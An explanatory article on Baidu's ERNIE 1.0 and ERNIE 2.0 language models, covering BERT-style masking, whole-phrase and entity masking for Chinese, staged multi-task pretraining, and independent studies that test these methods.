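# Baidu's ERNIE 1.0 and ERNIE 2.0 language models

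## BERT and the difficulty of Chinese text

ERNIE 1.0 and ERNIE 2.0 are language models that the Chinese search company Baidu released in 2019. They turn text into lists of numbers that other software can use to classify a review, match two questions or find an answer in a passage. They do not hold conversations or compose text. Baidu's researchers based both on BERT, which Google published in October 2018, keeping most of its design and mainly changing the training. ERNIE 1.0 learns by filling in whole phrases and names, where BERT mostly fills in single words or characters, and ERNIE 2.0 adds further training tasks in stages. ERNIE stands for "Enhanced Representation through kNowledge IntEgration" and, like BERT, is the name of a Sesame Street character. The first model was originally called just ERNIE, and *ERNIE 2.0* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) added the "1.0" to distinguish it from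 the second.

ERNIE drew wider notice in December 2019, when Baidu announced in Synced's *Baidu’s Pre-training Model ERNIE Achieves New NLP Benchmark Record* (2019) that an improved version had scored 90.1 on GLUE, an English test of language understanding. No system had passed 90 before, and people average about 87. Part of the appeal was how Baidu had developed the method. In MIT Technology Review's *Baidu has a new trick for teaching AI the meaning of language*, Hao Tian, chief architect of Baidu Research, explained that the team had started with certain characteristics of Chinese and then found that the method also worked beyond Chinese.

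### How BERT works

BERT is a Transformer encoder. A Transformer is a type of neural network, introduced by Google researchers in 2017, in which each position in a sequence draws information from other positions. In an encoder, each position can draw on positions both before and after it. *Open Sourcing BERT* (Devlin and Chang, 2018) gives the example "I accessed the bank account". A left-to-right model represents "bank" using only "I accessed the" as context, while BERT also uses "account".

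The software cuts the text into tokens, which in English are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. Each token becomes a vector (a list of numbers) that combines the token's identity, its position and whether it belongs to the first or second of two text segments. The layers of the network then rework all the vectors together. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a base model with 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million parameters, and a large model with 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and 340 million parameters. ERNIE 1.0 has the same layer count and vector length as the base model. ERNIE 2.0 comes in two sizes, which match the base and large models in those respects.

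Pretraining, the first stage and the one that takes the most computation, needs only unlabelled text. Google pretrained BERT on about 800 million words from books and 2.5 billion words from Wikipedia, using two tasks.

BERT's main training task is masked language modelling, in which it predicts tokens that the training program has hidden. Given "the man went to the ___ . he bought a ___ of milk", the model should produce "store" and "gallon". The tokens have to be hidden because BERT reads in both directions, and over many layers information about a word can travel to its neighbours and back. If the word were visible, the model could copy it. The program picks 15% of the positions at random for prediction. It puts a special mask symbol at 80% of these and a random token at 10%, and leaves the original in place at the remaining 10%. It doesn't mask them all because the mask symbol never appears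 in later use, and a model trained to make predictions only at mask symbols would be poorly prepared for ordinary text.

Formally, if *M* is the set of chosen positions, *x<sub>i</sub>* the original token at position *i* and *x̃* the altered text, training reduces

−Σ<sub>i∈M</sub> log *p*(*x<sub>i</sub>* | *x̃*).

At each chosen position, the training loss is higher when the model gives the correct token a lower probability. The model uses the same altered text to predict each token separately, even when two hidden tokens are adjacent.

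In the second task, BERT predicts whether one sentence followed another in the source text. Half the pairs are consecutive sentences, and in the rest the second sentence is chosen at random from elsewhere. For example, "the man went to the store" might be paired with the sentence that followed it, "he bought a gallon of milk", or with "penguins are flightless". BERT's final accuracy was 97 to 98%, which suggests that the task is not hard. A task like this, used alongside the prediction of hidden tokens, is called an auxiliary task, and ERNIE 2.0 has several.

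A pretrained BERT model can predict missing words, but it needs fine-tuning to do tasks such as classification. A developer adds a small output layer and continues training the whole model on labelled examples of one task. To sort texts into *K* classes, BERT places a special token at the front of every input and uses that token's final vector *C* to represent the whole text. The new layer is a table of weights *W*, with one row per class, and the class probabilities are softmax(*CW*ᵀ), where softmax is a function that turns scores into probabilities summing to one. With two classes, this layer adds 1,536 weights to the base model's 110 million. To label individual tokens, such as those in names, the output layer uses each token's own vector.

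The split between pretraining and fine-tuning suits a field where, as Devlin and Chang point out, most labelled datasets contain only a few thousand or a few hundred thousand examples. It also leaves users with little computation to do. According to Google's notes on its BERT code, headed *Smaller BERT Models* (2020), pretraining takes four days on 4 to 16 of the company's Cloud TPU machines, while fine-tuning for any result in the BERT paper takes an hour or less on one. BERT-large scored 80.5 on GLUE, compared with 72.8 for OpenAI's GPT.

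### Characters, words and easy guesses

Unlike English text, which marks most word boundaries with spaces, Chinese text does not mark them, and experts disagree about where they fall. *Is Word Segmentation Necessary for Deep Learning of Chinese Representations?* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2019) shows how two standard collections of segmented text divide a sentence meaning "Yao Ming reaches the final". One treats the basketball player's name, 姚明, as a single word. The other splits it into surname and given name, and also splits the word for "final" in two.

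Software can still divide Chinese text into words, but the resulting vocabulary is large and has many rare words. Meng and colleagues segmented a well-known collection of text into 615,194 words, of which 50,266 were distinct, and nearly half of those distinct words occurred only once. A model can learn little about a word from one occurrence. In their comparisons on language modelling, translation, sentence matching and text classification, models that read characters almost always outperformed models that read words. Most of these models were older recurrent networks, so the result applies to BERT only by analogy, but it suggests that characters are a sensible unit.

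Google's Chinese BERT treats every Chinese character as a token. In *ERNIE*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) kept this approach for ERNIE 1.0. Their software adds spaces around each character before splitting the text. The difficulty arises when training hides the characters individually.

How often this matters depends on how long Chinese words are. Of 99,121 distinct words from film and television subtitles, only 5.4% have one character, while 46.2% have two and 24.7% have three, according to figures in *LexCHI*, a vocabulary test for Chinese. In running text, words with more than one character are only a slight majority, because the most common words are short. Of the 10,117 words in the *Hong Kong Corpus of Chinese Sentence and Passage Reading*, 46.3% have one character and 50.4% have two. But BERT's training selects characters rather than words, and about 71% of the characters in the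 Hong Kong texts belong to a word with more than one character.

Hugging Face's *Bert-base-chinese*, the model card for Google's Chinese model, confirms that the program masked each piece independently. If every character has a 15% chance of selection, then when the program selects one character of a two-character word, it leaves the other unselected roughly 85% of the time. When it selects one character of a three-character word, it leaves both others unselected about 72% of the time (0.85²). It selects all three characters in about one of every 300 occurrences of a three-character word (0.15³).

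The characters in 波士顿, the Chinese name for Boston, stand for sounds, though individually they mean roughly "wave", "scholar" and "pause". The training text might contain the sentence 波士顿是马萨诸塞州的首府, "Boston is the capital of Massachusetts".

- With one character hidden, the model gets 波_顿是马萨诸塞州的首府. Hardly anything except 士 fits between 波 and 顿. A model that has memorised the spelling of the name can answer correctly and ignore the rest of the sentence.
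- With all three hidden, it gets \_ \_ \_是马萨诸塞州的首府. The blanks give away the length of the answer and nothing more. The useful evidence is now "is the capital of Massachusetts", and to do well the model has to connect the city with the state.

Sun and colleagues make this argument with an English sentence about the Harry Potter novels. A model can restore half of "Harry Potter" from the other half, they write, and so gets no practice in linking the books to J. K. Rowling. Google's engineers saw a similar problem with rare English words. BERT's vocabulary lacks "philammon", so BERT splits it into "phil", "am" and "mon", and *Smaller BERT Models* describes the original task as "too 'easy'" for words split this way. Their remedy was whole-word masking, which hides all the pieces of a word together. In English the problem affects only words missing from the vocabulary, but in Chinese it affects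 every word of two or more characters, including common ones such as 模型 ("model") and 预测 ("predict"), which Cui, Che and colleagues (2019) use as examples in *Pre-Training with Whole Word Masking for Chinese BERT*.

An easy exercise may still be useful. The Chinese word for "cellphone", 手机, combines the characters for "hand" and "machine", and *Is Whole Word Masking Always Better for Chinese BERT?* (2022) raises the concern that a model never learns how the two go together if both are always masked at once. In that study's tests, whole-word masking was key to good results when the model had to handle more than one character, but the choice of masking made very little difference on ordinary sentence-level tasks. The Boston argument is therefore a plausible account of what a model might learn, but only experiments can show how much it matters in practice.

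### What GLUE measures

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is a set of nine English tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, assembled from existing collections. One task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and another is to judge whether a film review is favourable. Three involve judging whether two sentences or questions mean the same thing. The other four test inference, mostly whether one sentence follows from another, and one of them is a puzzle about what a pronoun refers to. Teams run their models on test items whose answers the organisers largely keep private, upload the predictions to a website and receive a score for each task. The ranking uses the average of the nine scores, with every task weighted equally, so the 146 test items in the pronoun puzzle count as much as the 391,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora.

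MIT Technology Review reported that the nine GLUE tests include picking out the names of people and organisations, and Language Magazine repeated the point about people's names. None of the nine tasks involves finding names. Wang and colleagues use "Named Entities" in the GLUE paper as a label in a separate diagnostic set of 1,100 examples, which is for studying errors and does not count towards the average. The magazines' mistake matters because ERNIE 1.0 trains on hidden names, so if GLUE tested name-finding, a high score would be fairly direct evidence for that method. Baidu did test ERNIE 1.0 on finding names, but with a Chinese collection unrelated to GLUE.

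### Dates, and another ERNIE

The main events fall within fourteen months or so.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2018 | Google publishes the BERT paper |
| 3 November 2018 | Google releases a Chinese BERT, in the base size only |
| 16 March 2019 | Baidu releases the code of ERNIE 1.0; the paper follows on 19 April |
| 31 May 2019 | Google releases English BERT-large models with whole-word masking |
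| July 2019 | Baidu publishes ERNIE 2.0 |
| December 2019 | Baidu announces the GLUE score of 90.1 |

Baidu released its code eleven weeks before Google's whole-word models came out. Cui and colleagues, of the Harbin Institute of Technology and the speech-technology company iFLYTEK, acknowledge that Baidu was first and describe ERNIE as having "a similar spirit". They adapted Google's version to Chinese in June 2019.

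A second model called ERNIE appeared in the same spring, and it is easy to confuse with Baidu's because both are meant to add "knowledge" to BERT. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019), from Tsinghua University and Huawei, used the word in a more literal sense in *ERNIE*. They give the example of two statements, that Bob Dylan wrote "Blowin' in the Wind" and that he wrote "Chronicles: Volume One". A reader who does not know that the first is a song and the second a book will struggle to work out that Dylan is both a songwriter and an author.

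Their system therefore looks such things up by matching names in the text to entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts. A separate algorithm computed a vector for each entry beforehand, using about 5 million entries and 24 million facts. The upper six layers of the network merge these vectors with those of the words. During pretraining, the program also hides some of the matches, and the model has to choose the right entry from those in the sentence.

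Baidu's ERNIE does not use such a database. Phrases and names only determine which tokens the training program hides, and the model has to learn anything about Boston or Rowling from the text. Zhang and colleagues call the shared name a coincidence, and the dates support them. They submitted their paper to a conference whose deadline was 4 March 2019, twelve days before Baidu's code appeared. Their model was trained on English Wikipedia, so it is not included in comparisons of Chinese models.

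## ERNIE 1.0: hiding whole phrases and names

ERNIE 1.0 hides all the characters of a name like Boston at once. Baidu trained the model in three stages that differ in what the training program hides. Sun and colleagues illustrate the stages with an English sentence that introduces Harry Potter as "a series of fantasy novels written by British author J. K. Rowling".

| Stage | What the model gets |
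|---|---|
| Characters (words in English) | \_ Potter is a series \_ fantasy novels \_ by British author J. \_ Rowling |
| Phrases | Harry Potter is \_ \_ \_ fantasy novels \_ by British author \_ \_ \_ |
| Entities | Harry Potter is a series \_ fantasy novels \_ by British author \_ \_ \_ |

The character stage works like BERT's masking, so some hidden words are easy to guess, such as "Harry" when "Potter" is visible. The phrase stage selects a few phrases and hides every word in them, so all of "a series of" is hidden at once. The entity stage does the same with the names of people, places, organisations and products. When "J. K. Rowling" is hidden, the main clues to the author are "Harry Potter", "fantasy novels" and "British author".

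The illustration is only approximate. The phrase row hides seven of the fifteen words, while Sun and colleagues give the 15% rate only for the character stage. It also already hides Rowling's name, so phrases and entities overlap. In Chinese, word-segmentation software sets the phrase boundaries, so the phrase stage probably often works much like whole-word masking.

The training loss has the same form as BERT's, and only the choice of positions changes. For the author's name it is

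−log *p*(J. | *x̃*) − log *p*(K. | *x̃*) − log *p*(Rowling | *x̃*),

where *x̃* is the altered sentence. As in BERT, the three guesses are separate, so to get them all right the model has to work out the whole name from the context at each position.

### What "knowledge" means

Baidu calls this method knowledge masking, but the only knowledge it adds is where phrases and names begin and end. To find phrases, the researchers used software that groups words together for English and segmentation tools for Chinese. They also ran an analysis to find named entities. The model receives no facts about those names, unlike Zhang and colleagues' ERNIE, a different model that incorporates a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts).

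The tools are needed only for pretraining, since ERNIE still reads single characters. But if they miss a name, the program cannot treat the name's characters as a unit. Sun and colleagues neither name the tools nor report how accurate they were.

### The training text and the dialogue task

Baidu's researchers drew on four sources:

| Source | Sentences |
|---|---|
| Baidu Tieba, a discussion forum | 54 million |
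| Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia | 51 million |
| Baidu news | 47 million |
| Chinese Wikipedia | 21 million |

Baidu's own sites therefore supplied about 88% of the sentences. The encyclopedia text was formal, and the news included recent names of films, actors and football teams. The researchers converted traditional characters to simplified ones and English capitals to lower case, and used a vocabulary of 17,964 characters. ERNIE 1.0 beat Google's Chinese BERT on all five tasks in Baidu's tests, but Google had trained its model on Chinese Wikipedia, so the two models differed in training data as well as masking.

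Sun and colleagues report no test for bias in this paper or the ERNIE 2.0 paper. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) compared word vectors trained on Baidu Baike with vectors trained on Chinese Wikipedia. The Baidu Baike vectors linked democracy more closely with negative words and the Communist Party more closely with positive ones. Yang and Roberts did not test ERNIE.

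Baidu also used the forum text for an auxiliary task called the dialogue language model, because questions that receive the same reply often have similar meanings. In place of BERT's segment labels, ERNIE's input marked each token as part of a query or a response. A thread could have three turns, such as a query, a response and another query. In the paper's example, one person asks the other's age, gets the answer "8" and then asks about their hometown. The model had to fill in hidden words using the whole exchange. Baidu also replaced a query or response in some threads with a random sentence, and the model had to predict whether the conversation was real. Training alternated between this task and ordinary masking.

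### Baidu's own evidence

To find out what the masking contributed, Sun and colleagues ran an ablation on XNLI, a test in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Using a tenth of the training text, they got these results:

| Text | What the program hid | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Characters | 76.8% |
| 10% | Characters and phrases | 77.3% |
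| 10% | Characters, phrases and entities | 77.6% |
| All | Characters, phrases and entities | 78.4% |

Hiding both phrases and entities raised test accuracy on XNLI by 0.8 points, and training on ten times as much text added another 0.8. Accuracy on a separate development set rose in the same order, which gives the result some support. However, the entity stage added only 0.3 points on the test set, and the researchers do not report how much scores vary from run to run. They also do not say whether the models trained for equally long, so the extra stages may have meant extra training. XNLI is also an odd choice for measuring the benefit of hiding names, and Baidu published no ablation on the name-finding task it had available.

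The evidence for the dialogue task is harder to interpret. A model trained only on Baidu Baike scored 75.9% on XNLI, and one trained on Baike and news scored 75.8%. When the researchers added forum conversations and the dialogue task, the score rose to 76.8%. They credit the task with the one-point gain, but the forum text was also new. Training another model on the forum text with masking alone would have separated the two effects.

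Baidu also tried a cloze test, in which a model fills a gap in a passage. Of the six examples in the paper, ERNIE gets five right and BERT gets none. In a passage about Cecilia Cheung's marriage, the gap is her husband's name. ERNIE fills it correctly, but BERT gives the name of one of their sons, which appears later in the text. For the founder of relativity, ERNIE gives Einstein and BERT gives a string of characters that is not a word.

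Both models get the capital of Australia wrong. ERNIE fills in 墨尔本 (Melbourne). BERT fills in 墨悉本, which is not a city but looks like Melbourne with a character from Sydney (悉尼) in the middle. A model that fills each blank separately can easily mix two candidates like this. Training on whole names may have helped ERNIE avoid this, which would be a benefit even when the answer is wrong. But six examples chosen by Baidu cannot show how often such mixing happens, and ERNIE also had the advantage of training on Baidu's much larger encyclopedia.

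### Do the units have to be phrases and names?

Baidu's ablation compares larger units with single characters, but leaves open whether the units need to be meaningful or whether hiding any run of neighbouring words would work as well. Joshi, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *SpanBERT*, tested this in English, citing Baidu's results as the reason. They trained five models that each hid about 15% of tokens and differed only in their masking.

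For the entity model, the program masked names half the time and random whole words the other half. For the noun-phrase model, it did the same with noun phrases in place of names. For random-span masking, it drew a length ℓ between 1 and 10 words, with probability proportional to 0.8<sup>ℓ−1</sup>, and then picked a starting word at random. These spans averaged 3.8 words and could cover text such as "novels written by British", which is neither a phrase nor a name.

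| Hidden units | SQuAD 2.0 | TriviaQA | Coreference | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | 83.8 | 76.3 | 77.7 | 86.7 |
| Whole words | 84.3 | 77.1 | 76.6 | 86.3 |
| Named entities | 84.8 | 78.7 | 75.6 | 86.0 |
| Noun phrases | 85.0 | 77.7 | 76.7 | 86.5 |
| Random spans | 85.4 | 78.8 | 76.4 | 87.0 |

SQuAD 2.0 and TriviaQA test how well the model finds answers in a text, and the F1 scores measure how far its answers overlap with the correct ones. On both, hiding names or noun phrases gave better scores than hiding single tokens, which is consistent with Baidu's argument. But hiding random spans gave even better scores, and it needs no language tools to identify names or phrases. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from hiding neighbouring words together, whether or not they form a name or phrase.

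The results in the other two columns are less favorable to entity masking. Hiding single tokens worked best for coreference, the task of working out which expressions refer to the same thing. On MNLI, the English collection from which XNLI comes, hiding entities scored 0.7 points below hiding single tokens, whereas hiding entities helped in Baidu's Chinese ablation.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *POSPAN*, later found a similar advantage for random spans when they trained an existing English model further. Random spans beat whole words on all nine tasks, including finding names, though by 1.4 points at most.

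These results weaken the case for hiding whole linguistic units in English, but they leave the question open for Chinese, where hiding single tokens breaks up far more words.

### Letting statistics choose the units

In its December 2019 announcement in Synced, Baidu wrote that ERNIE 1.0 hid too narrow a range of units and depended heavily on tools for recognising phrases and names. For its improved model, Baidu instead used statistical tests to extract likely units from a very large body of training text. An algorithm then calculated each unit's mutual information, a measure of how strongly its parts go together. These figures determined the probability of hiding each unit. The improved model, which scored 90.1 on GLUE, also used new tasks and more data, and Baidu published no separate test of the new hiding method.

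A fuller account of the idea comes from AI21 Labs, an Israeli company. Levine, Lenz and colleagues (2020), in *PMI-Masking*, made much the same criticism of knowledge masking and chose units by pointwise mutual information (PMI). For two words it is

PMI(*w*₁*w*₂) = log [ *p*(*w*₁*w*₂) / (*p*(*w*₁) *p*(*w*₂)) ].

The top of the fraction is how often the pair occurs, and the bottom is how often it would occur if the words were independent. Suppose each word makes up one in 10,000 words of a text. By chance, they would appear side by side about once in 100 million pairs. If they appear together once in a million, the ratio is 100. The score depends more on how strongly the words are associated than on how often the pair occurs. In the company's training text, "book is" appears 34,772 times and "boolean algebra" only 849 times, but "boolean algebra" ranks about 16,000th among word pairs and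 "book is" about 760,000th.

For sequences longer than two words, multiplying the probabilities of all the separate words in the bottom of the fraction can give misleading scores. "Kuala Lumpur is" gets a high score because its first two words belong together. Levine and colleagues instead consider every way of splitting a sequence into shorter pieces and keep the lowest score. Splitting off "is" gives a low score because it has little connection to "Kuala Lumpur", so the sequence drops from about 43,000th to 1.6 millionth among three-word sequences. "Editor in chief" has no such weak connection and rises from 210,000th to 33,000th.

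The company compiled a list of 800,000 sequences of two to five words, which covered about half the tokens in the text. After a million training steps, a model that hid these sequences scored 81.4 on SQuAD 2.0, compared with 80.3 for random spans and 79.6 for single tokens. With longer training on the same text, its lead over random spans narrowed from 1.1 points to 0.6. Levine and colleagues did not train a model that hid phrases and entities, so they did not compare their method directly with ERNIE's.

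The model trained with PMI was much worse than the single-token model at guessing one hidden token when all the others were visible. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely answers it was choosing between, was about 22, compared with about 3 for the single-token model. Yet it did better on the reading tasks. This fits Baidu's original complaint that filling in half a name is easy and has limited value.

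There may be other useful ways to choose which tokens to hide. In *Entropy-aware Masking for Masked Language Modeling*, Srinivasagan, Hartung and Georges (2026) hid the tokens that an existing model was least certain about. This raised a BERT-base model's average score on seven GLUE tasks from 73.3 to 75.0. But hiding the tokens the existing model was *most* certain about raised it to 74.8, so difficulty cannot fully explain the gain. The researchers used a small English training set and did not compare their method with hiding phrases or names.

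### Characters against whole words in Chinese

Another experiment by Levine and colleagues is closer to the Chinese problem. They shrank the vocabulary of an English BERT so that it split more words into pieces, then compared single-token masking with whole-word masking on SQuAD 2.0.

| Tokens per word | Single-token masking | Whole-word masking |
|---|---|---|
| 1.08 | 79.3 | 79.7 |
| 1.22 | 77.8 | 79.5 |
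| 2.06 | 72.8 | 77.6 |

Both methods did worse when words took up more tokens, partly because less text fit into the input, but the gap between them grew from 0.4 points to 4.8. Words in the Hong Kong reading texts described earlier average about 1.6 characters, which lies between the last two rows. This suggests that whole-word masking should help a Chinese model by a few points. However, the result may not carry over to Chinese, because an English fragment such as "igen", from "eigenvalue", means nothing by itself, unlike the "hand" and "machine" in 手机.

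For *Is Whole Word Masking Always Better for Chinese BERT?*, Dai and colleagues trained three Chinese models on the same 80 billion characters: one by hiding characters, one by hiding whole words and one by doing both. They then tested the models, without any fine-tuning, on correcting sentences written by learners of Chinese. The table gives the percentage of characters each model got right at the first attempt.

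| Correction | Characters | Whole words | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert one character | 77.2 | 56.6 | 71.3 |
| Replace one character | 67.4 | 34.8 | 59.2 |
| Insert two characters | 36.7 | 42.9 | 42.6 |
| Replace two characters | 20.4 | 25.7 | 26.5 |

Whole-word masking improved results on two-character gaps but made the model much worse at supplying a single character. The mixed model kept most of both abilities. Of the three, it is the closest to ERNIE 1.0, which was also trained on characters and larger units, but in successive stages. The order could matter, because when the researchers continued training Google's Chinese BERT with whole-word masking only, its score for inserting one character fell from 76.0 to 61.2. ERNIE's later stages may have caused a similar loss, which Baidu's tests would not have detected.

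After fine-tuning on six tasks, the models trained from scratch averaged 68.7 with character masking and 70.8 with whole-word masking. More than half of that difference came from one keyword-recognition task. When Dai and colleagues started from an existing Chinese RoBERTa model (a variant of BERT), the averages were 72.4 and 72.2. Starting from a well-trained model seems to remove most of any advantage that whole-word masking has.

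Researchers are still studying this question. Bai (2026), in *Tiny-Scale Chinese BERT Pretraining*, compared character masking with whole-word masking in models with only 8.7 million parameters, less than a tenth of BERT-base. Character masking did better on three of five measures, including telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones (19 out of 25, against 17). Whole-word masking was better at filling in facts (11 out of 50, against 8). The margins were small, and Bai trained each model only once and did not fine-tune any of them.

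Ant Group chose whole-word masking for a Chinese encoder trained on about 1.2 trillion tokens. In *Chinese ModernBERT with Whole-Word Masking*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that this masking helps with word-level tasks, but they give no comparative figures.

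## ERNIE 2.0: adding training tasks in stages

ERNIE 1.0 changed which tokens the training program hides, and ERNIE 2.0 keeps that task and adds others. Sun and colleagues argued that existing pretraining mostly teaches a model which words and sentences occur together, while ordinary text also carries information about names, sentence order and how one sentence relates to the next. A program can turn much of this information into training tasks without hand-labelled examples. Baidu wanted a framework that could accept a new task at any time, and a model that could learn it without forgetting the earlier ones.

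When a neural network trains on one task and then another, the updates that help with the new task can overwrite what it learned from the old one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Training on every task at once avoids the problem, but the developer then needs all the tasks at the start. Baidu's compromise, continual multi-task learning, adds one task at a time and keeps training the model on the earlier ones.

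### The seven tasks

Baidu sorted its tasks into three groups, according to whether they concern words, the structure of a text or its meaning.

| Group | Task | What the model reads | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Knowledge masking | Text with phrases and names hidden | The hidden tokens |
| Words | Capitalisation | A passage | Whether each word has a capital letter |
| Words | Token-document relation | One segment of a document | Whether each token also occurs in the document's other segments |
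| Structure | Sentence reordering | A paragraph cut into pieces and shuffled | The original order |
| Structure | Sentence distance | Two sentences | Whether they are neighbours, come from separate places in one document, or come from different documents |
| Meaning | Discourse relation | Two sentences | How they are related, for example by contrast |
| Meaning | Search relevance | A search query and the title of a page | Whether the title is strongly relevant, weakly relevant or irrelevant |

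Knowledge masking comes from ERNIE 1.0 and trains the initial model. The capitalisation task is meant to combine the strengths of two kinds of English model. Models that keep capital letters are better at finding names, while models that ignore them do better on some other tasks.

The token-document task is meant to teach the model which words are important. In an article about volcanoes, "lava" probably appears in several segments and "Tuesday" in only one. But "the" appears throughout the article too, so the words labeled positive include the most common filler words as well as words about the topic, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge.

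For sentence reordering, the program cuts a paragraph into *n* pieces, where *n* is at most some limit *m*, and shuffles them. Since *n* pieces can stand in *n*! different orders, Baidu treats the task as a choice among

*k* = Σ<sub>n=1</sub><sup>m</sup> *n*!

classes. With *m* = 3 that makes 1 + 2 + 6 = 9. The number climbs quickly, to 33 for four pieces and 153 for five, so the method only suits paragraphs cut into a few parts.

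Sentence distance is a harder version of BERT's next-sentence task. It adds a class for two sentences that are from the same document but not adjacent. Such sentences are often about the same subject, so shared vocabulary is a less reliable clue that two sentences are adjacent.

For the discourse relation task, Baidu used an English dataset that other researchers had mined using discourse markers, which are linking expressions such as "however". It built a similar Chinese dataset automatically.

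In the search task, the labels come from how people use Baidu's search engine. A query and a title count as strongly relevant if the user clicked on the title, weakly relevant if the title appeared in the results but the user did not click on it, and irrelevant if the title was chosen at random. These labels cost nothing to produce, but they are rough, since a user may skip a relevant title because the one above it already answered the question. The search data came to 4.5 billion tokens, about 30% of the Chinese pretraining text, and few organisations outside Baidu could have assembled a similar dataset.

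The English and Chinese models each trained on five of the seven tasks, according to Sun and colleagues' notes to the released code. Both trained on knowledge masking, sentence reordering and discourse relation. The English model added capitalisation and the token-document task, and the Chinese model added sentence distance and search relevance. Chinese has no capital letters and Baidu lists no English search data, which explains two of the differences. It is less obvious why the Chinese model wasn't trained on the token-document task or the English model on sentence distance.

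### One encoder for every task

All the pre-training tasks train the same Transformer encoder, so each can use what the encoder learned from the others. Sun and colleagues gave each task a number with its own learned vector, called a task embedding, so that the model can tell the tasks apart. The input at each position combines this vector with the ones BERT already uses. A fine-tuning task, such as classifying reviews, has no number of its own, and the researchers write that any existing number can be used.

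Each task has its own loss, of one of two kinds. A token-level loss adds up errors over positions. For capitalisation, where *c<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if word *i* has a capital and 0 if it does not, it has the form

−Σ<sub>i</sub> log *p*(*c<sub>i</sub>* | *x*).

A sentence-level loss scores one prediction for the whole input *x*, such as the label BERT assigns when it classifies a text. For reordering, the loss is −log *p*(*y* | *x*), where *y* is the correct order out of *k* possibilities. The framework lets developers combine one or more sentence-level losses with several token-level ones. For example, a model could restore the order of a shuffled paragraph and fill in its hidden words in the same step. Whether Baidu trained this way affects how to interpret the independent test described below.

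### The schedule

Baidu illustrated the staged method with four tasks and 200,000 training steps.

| Task | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| 2 | – | 30,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| 3 | – | – | 40,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| 4 | – | – | – | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| All | 20,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 80,000 | 200,000 |

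Each stage starts from the previous stage's final weights. The new task gets the most steps, and each earlier task gets 10,000 as rehearsal. The step counts are set so that all tasks introduced so far have the same total at the end of each stage. Both tasks have had 30,000 steps after stage 2, and all three have had 40,000 after stage 3. A developer could therefore add a fifth task by extending the table with a stage of 60,000 steps for the new task and 10,000 for each of the other four.

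The drawback is that each stage takes longer than the one before. With *N* tasks the total is 10,000 × *N*(*N* + 1) steps, so going from four tasks to eight would raise it from 200,000 to 720,000. Each earlier task also gets a smaller share of the rehearsal, and by stage 4 the model spends only one step in eight on the first task.

These round numbers come from an experiment. For the full models, Sun and colleagues report training each task until its results stopped improving and raising the learning rate gradually over the first 4,000 steps of each. They trained the base model on 48 Nvidia V100 processors and the large one on 64.

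### Baidu's comparison

Baidu tested the schedule against two alternatives, training on the tasks strictly one after another and training on all of them from the start. The researchers used a 10% sample of the data and trained for 50,000 steps per task with each method. They then fine-tuned on three GLUE tasks: MNLI (inference), SST-2 (film reviews) and MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same).

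| Method | MNLI | SST-2 | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task at a time | 77.3 | 86.4 | 82.5 |
| All tasks together | 78.7 | 87.5 | 83.0 |
| Staged, with rehearsal | 79.0 | 87.8 | 84.0 |

Dropping each task when the next one arrives is clearly the worst choice, scoring 1.4 to 1.7 points below the staged method, as expected if the model forgets earlier tasks. The evidence for staging over training on all the tasks together is much weaker, with a margin of 0.3 points on MNLI and SST-2 and 1.0 on MRPC. MRPC has only 408 development pairs and about 1,700 test pairs, so one point is about 4 or 17 pairs, depending on the set used. Based on these figures, a developer who already has all the tasks would gain little from staging them.

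The comparison also doesn't show which tasks are worth having, and Baidu published no ablation that added or removed a single task. ERNIE 2.0 beat BERT, but it was also trained on different text, including nearly 5 billion tokens of English dialogue, so its scores cannot show whether a particular task, such as predicting capital letters, helped.

### An independent test

Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz (2020), of the University of Toronto, studied that question in *On Losses for Modern Language Models*. They trained models of BERT-base size on 10 billion tokens of books and Wikipedia, each on predicting hidden tokens plus one auxiliary task. They then averaged each model's scores on the GLUE development sets, excluding the pronoun-resolution task, WNLI. Repeating every run was impractical, so they trained three of the models five times each and used the largest standard deviation, 0.27 points,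 as an estimate for all the models.

Two of their fourteen auxiliary tasks are Baidu's own, and two more are close relatives.

| Auxiliary task | Relation to Baidu's task | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.8 |
| Capitalisation | The same | 78.2 |
| Sentence distance | The same | 78.7 |
| Putting two sentences in order | A simpler form of sentence reordering | 79.1 |
| A token's frequency in the rest of the document | Similar to the token-document task | 79.2 |

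The capitalisation task made the model worse by about two standard deviations, and the sentence distance task made no real difference. The other two tasks did slightly better than no auxiliary task. Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz count them among six tasks that helped, though the gains of 0.3 and 0.4 points are smaller than the two standard deviations they used to mark a notable result. Some individual scores changed much more than the averages. Ordering sentences raised accuracy on RTE, a small inference task, from 60.6 to 66.1, but lowered the score for judging grammar from 51.5 to 44.1.

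They suggest that sentence distance did not help because training a model to recognise sentences from different documents sometimes means putting two unrelated passages in one input, which leaves half as much context for predicting the hidden words. They tested this by splitting the input as BERT's next-sentence task does, but without training the model to predict anything about the split. The split alone lowered the scores.

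The study left out the discourse relation and search relevance tasks because both need more than plain unlabelled text. So there is still no independent evidence on the tasks for which Baidu had the most unusual data.

Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz then compared ways of combining tasks. They used hidden-token prediction, sentence ordering, a measure of how distinctive each word is to its document, and Quick Thoughts, in which the model picks a sentence's continuation from a batch of candidates. Quick Thoughts had been the best single auxiliary task, at 80.3.

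| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Hidden-token prediction alone | 78.8 |
| Baidu's schedule, as reconstructed | 78.4 |
| Switching between all four tasks at every step | 79.4 |
| Adding tasks gradually and summing their losses | 80.6 |
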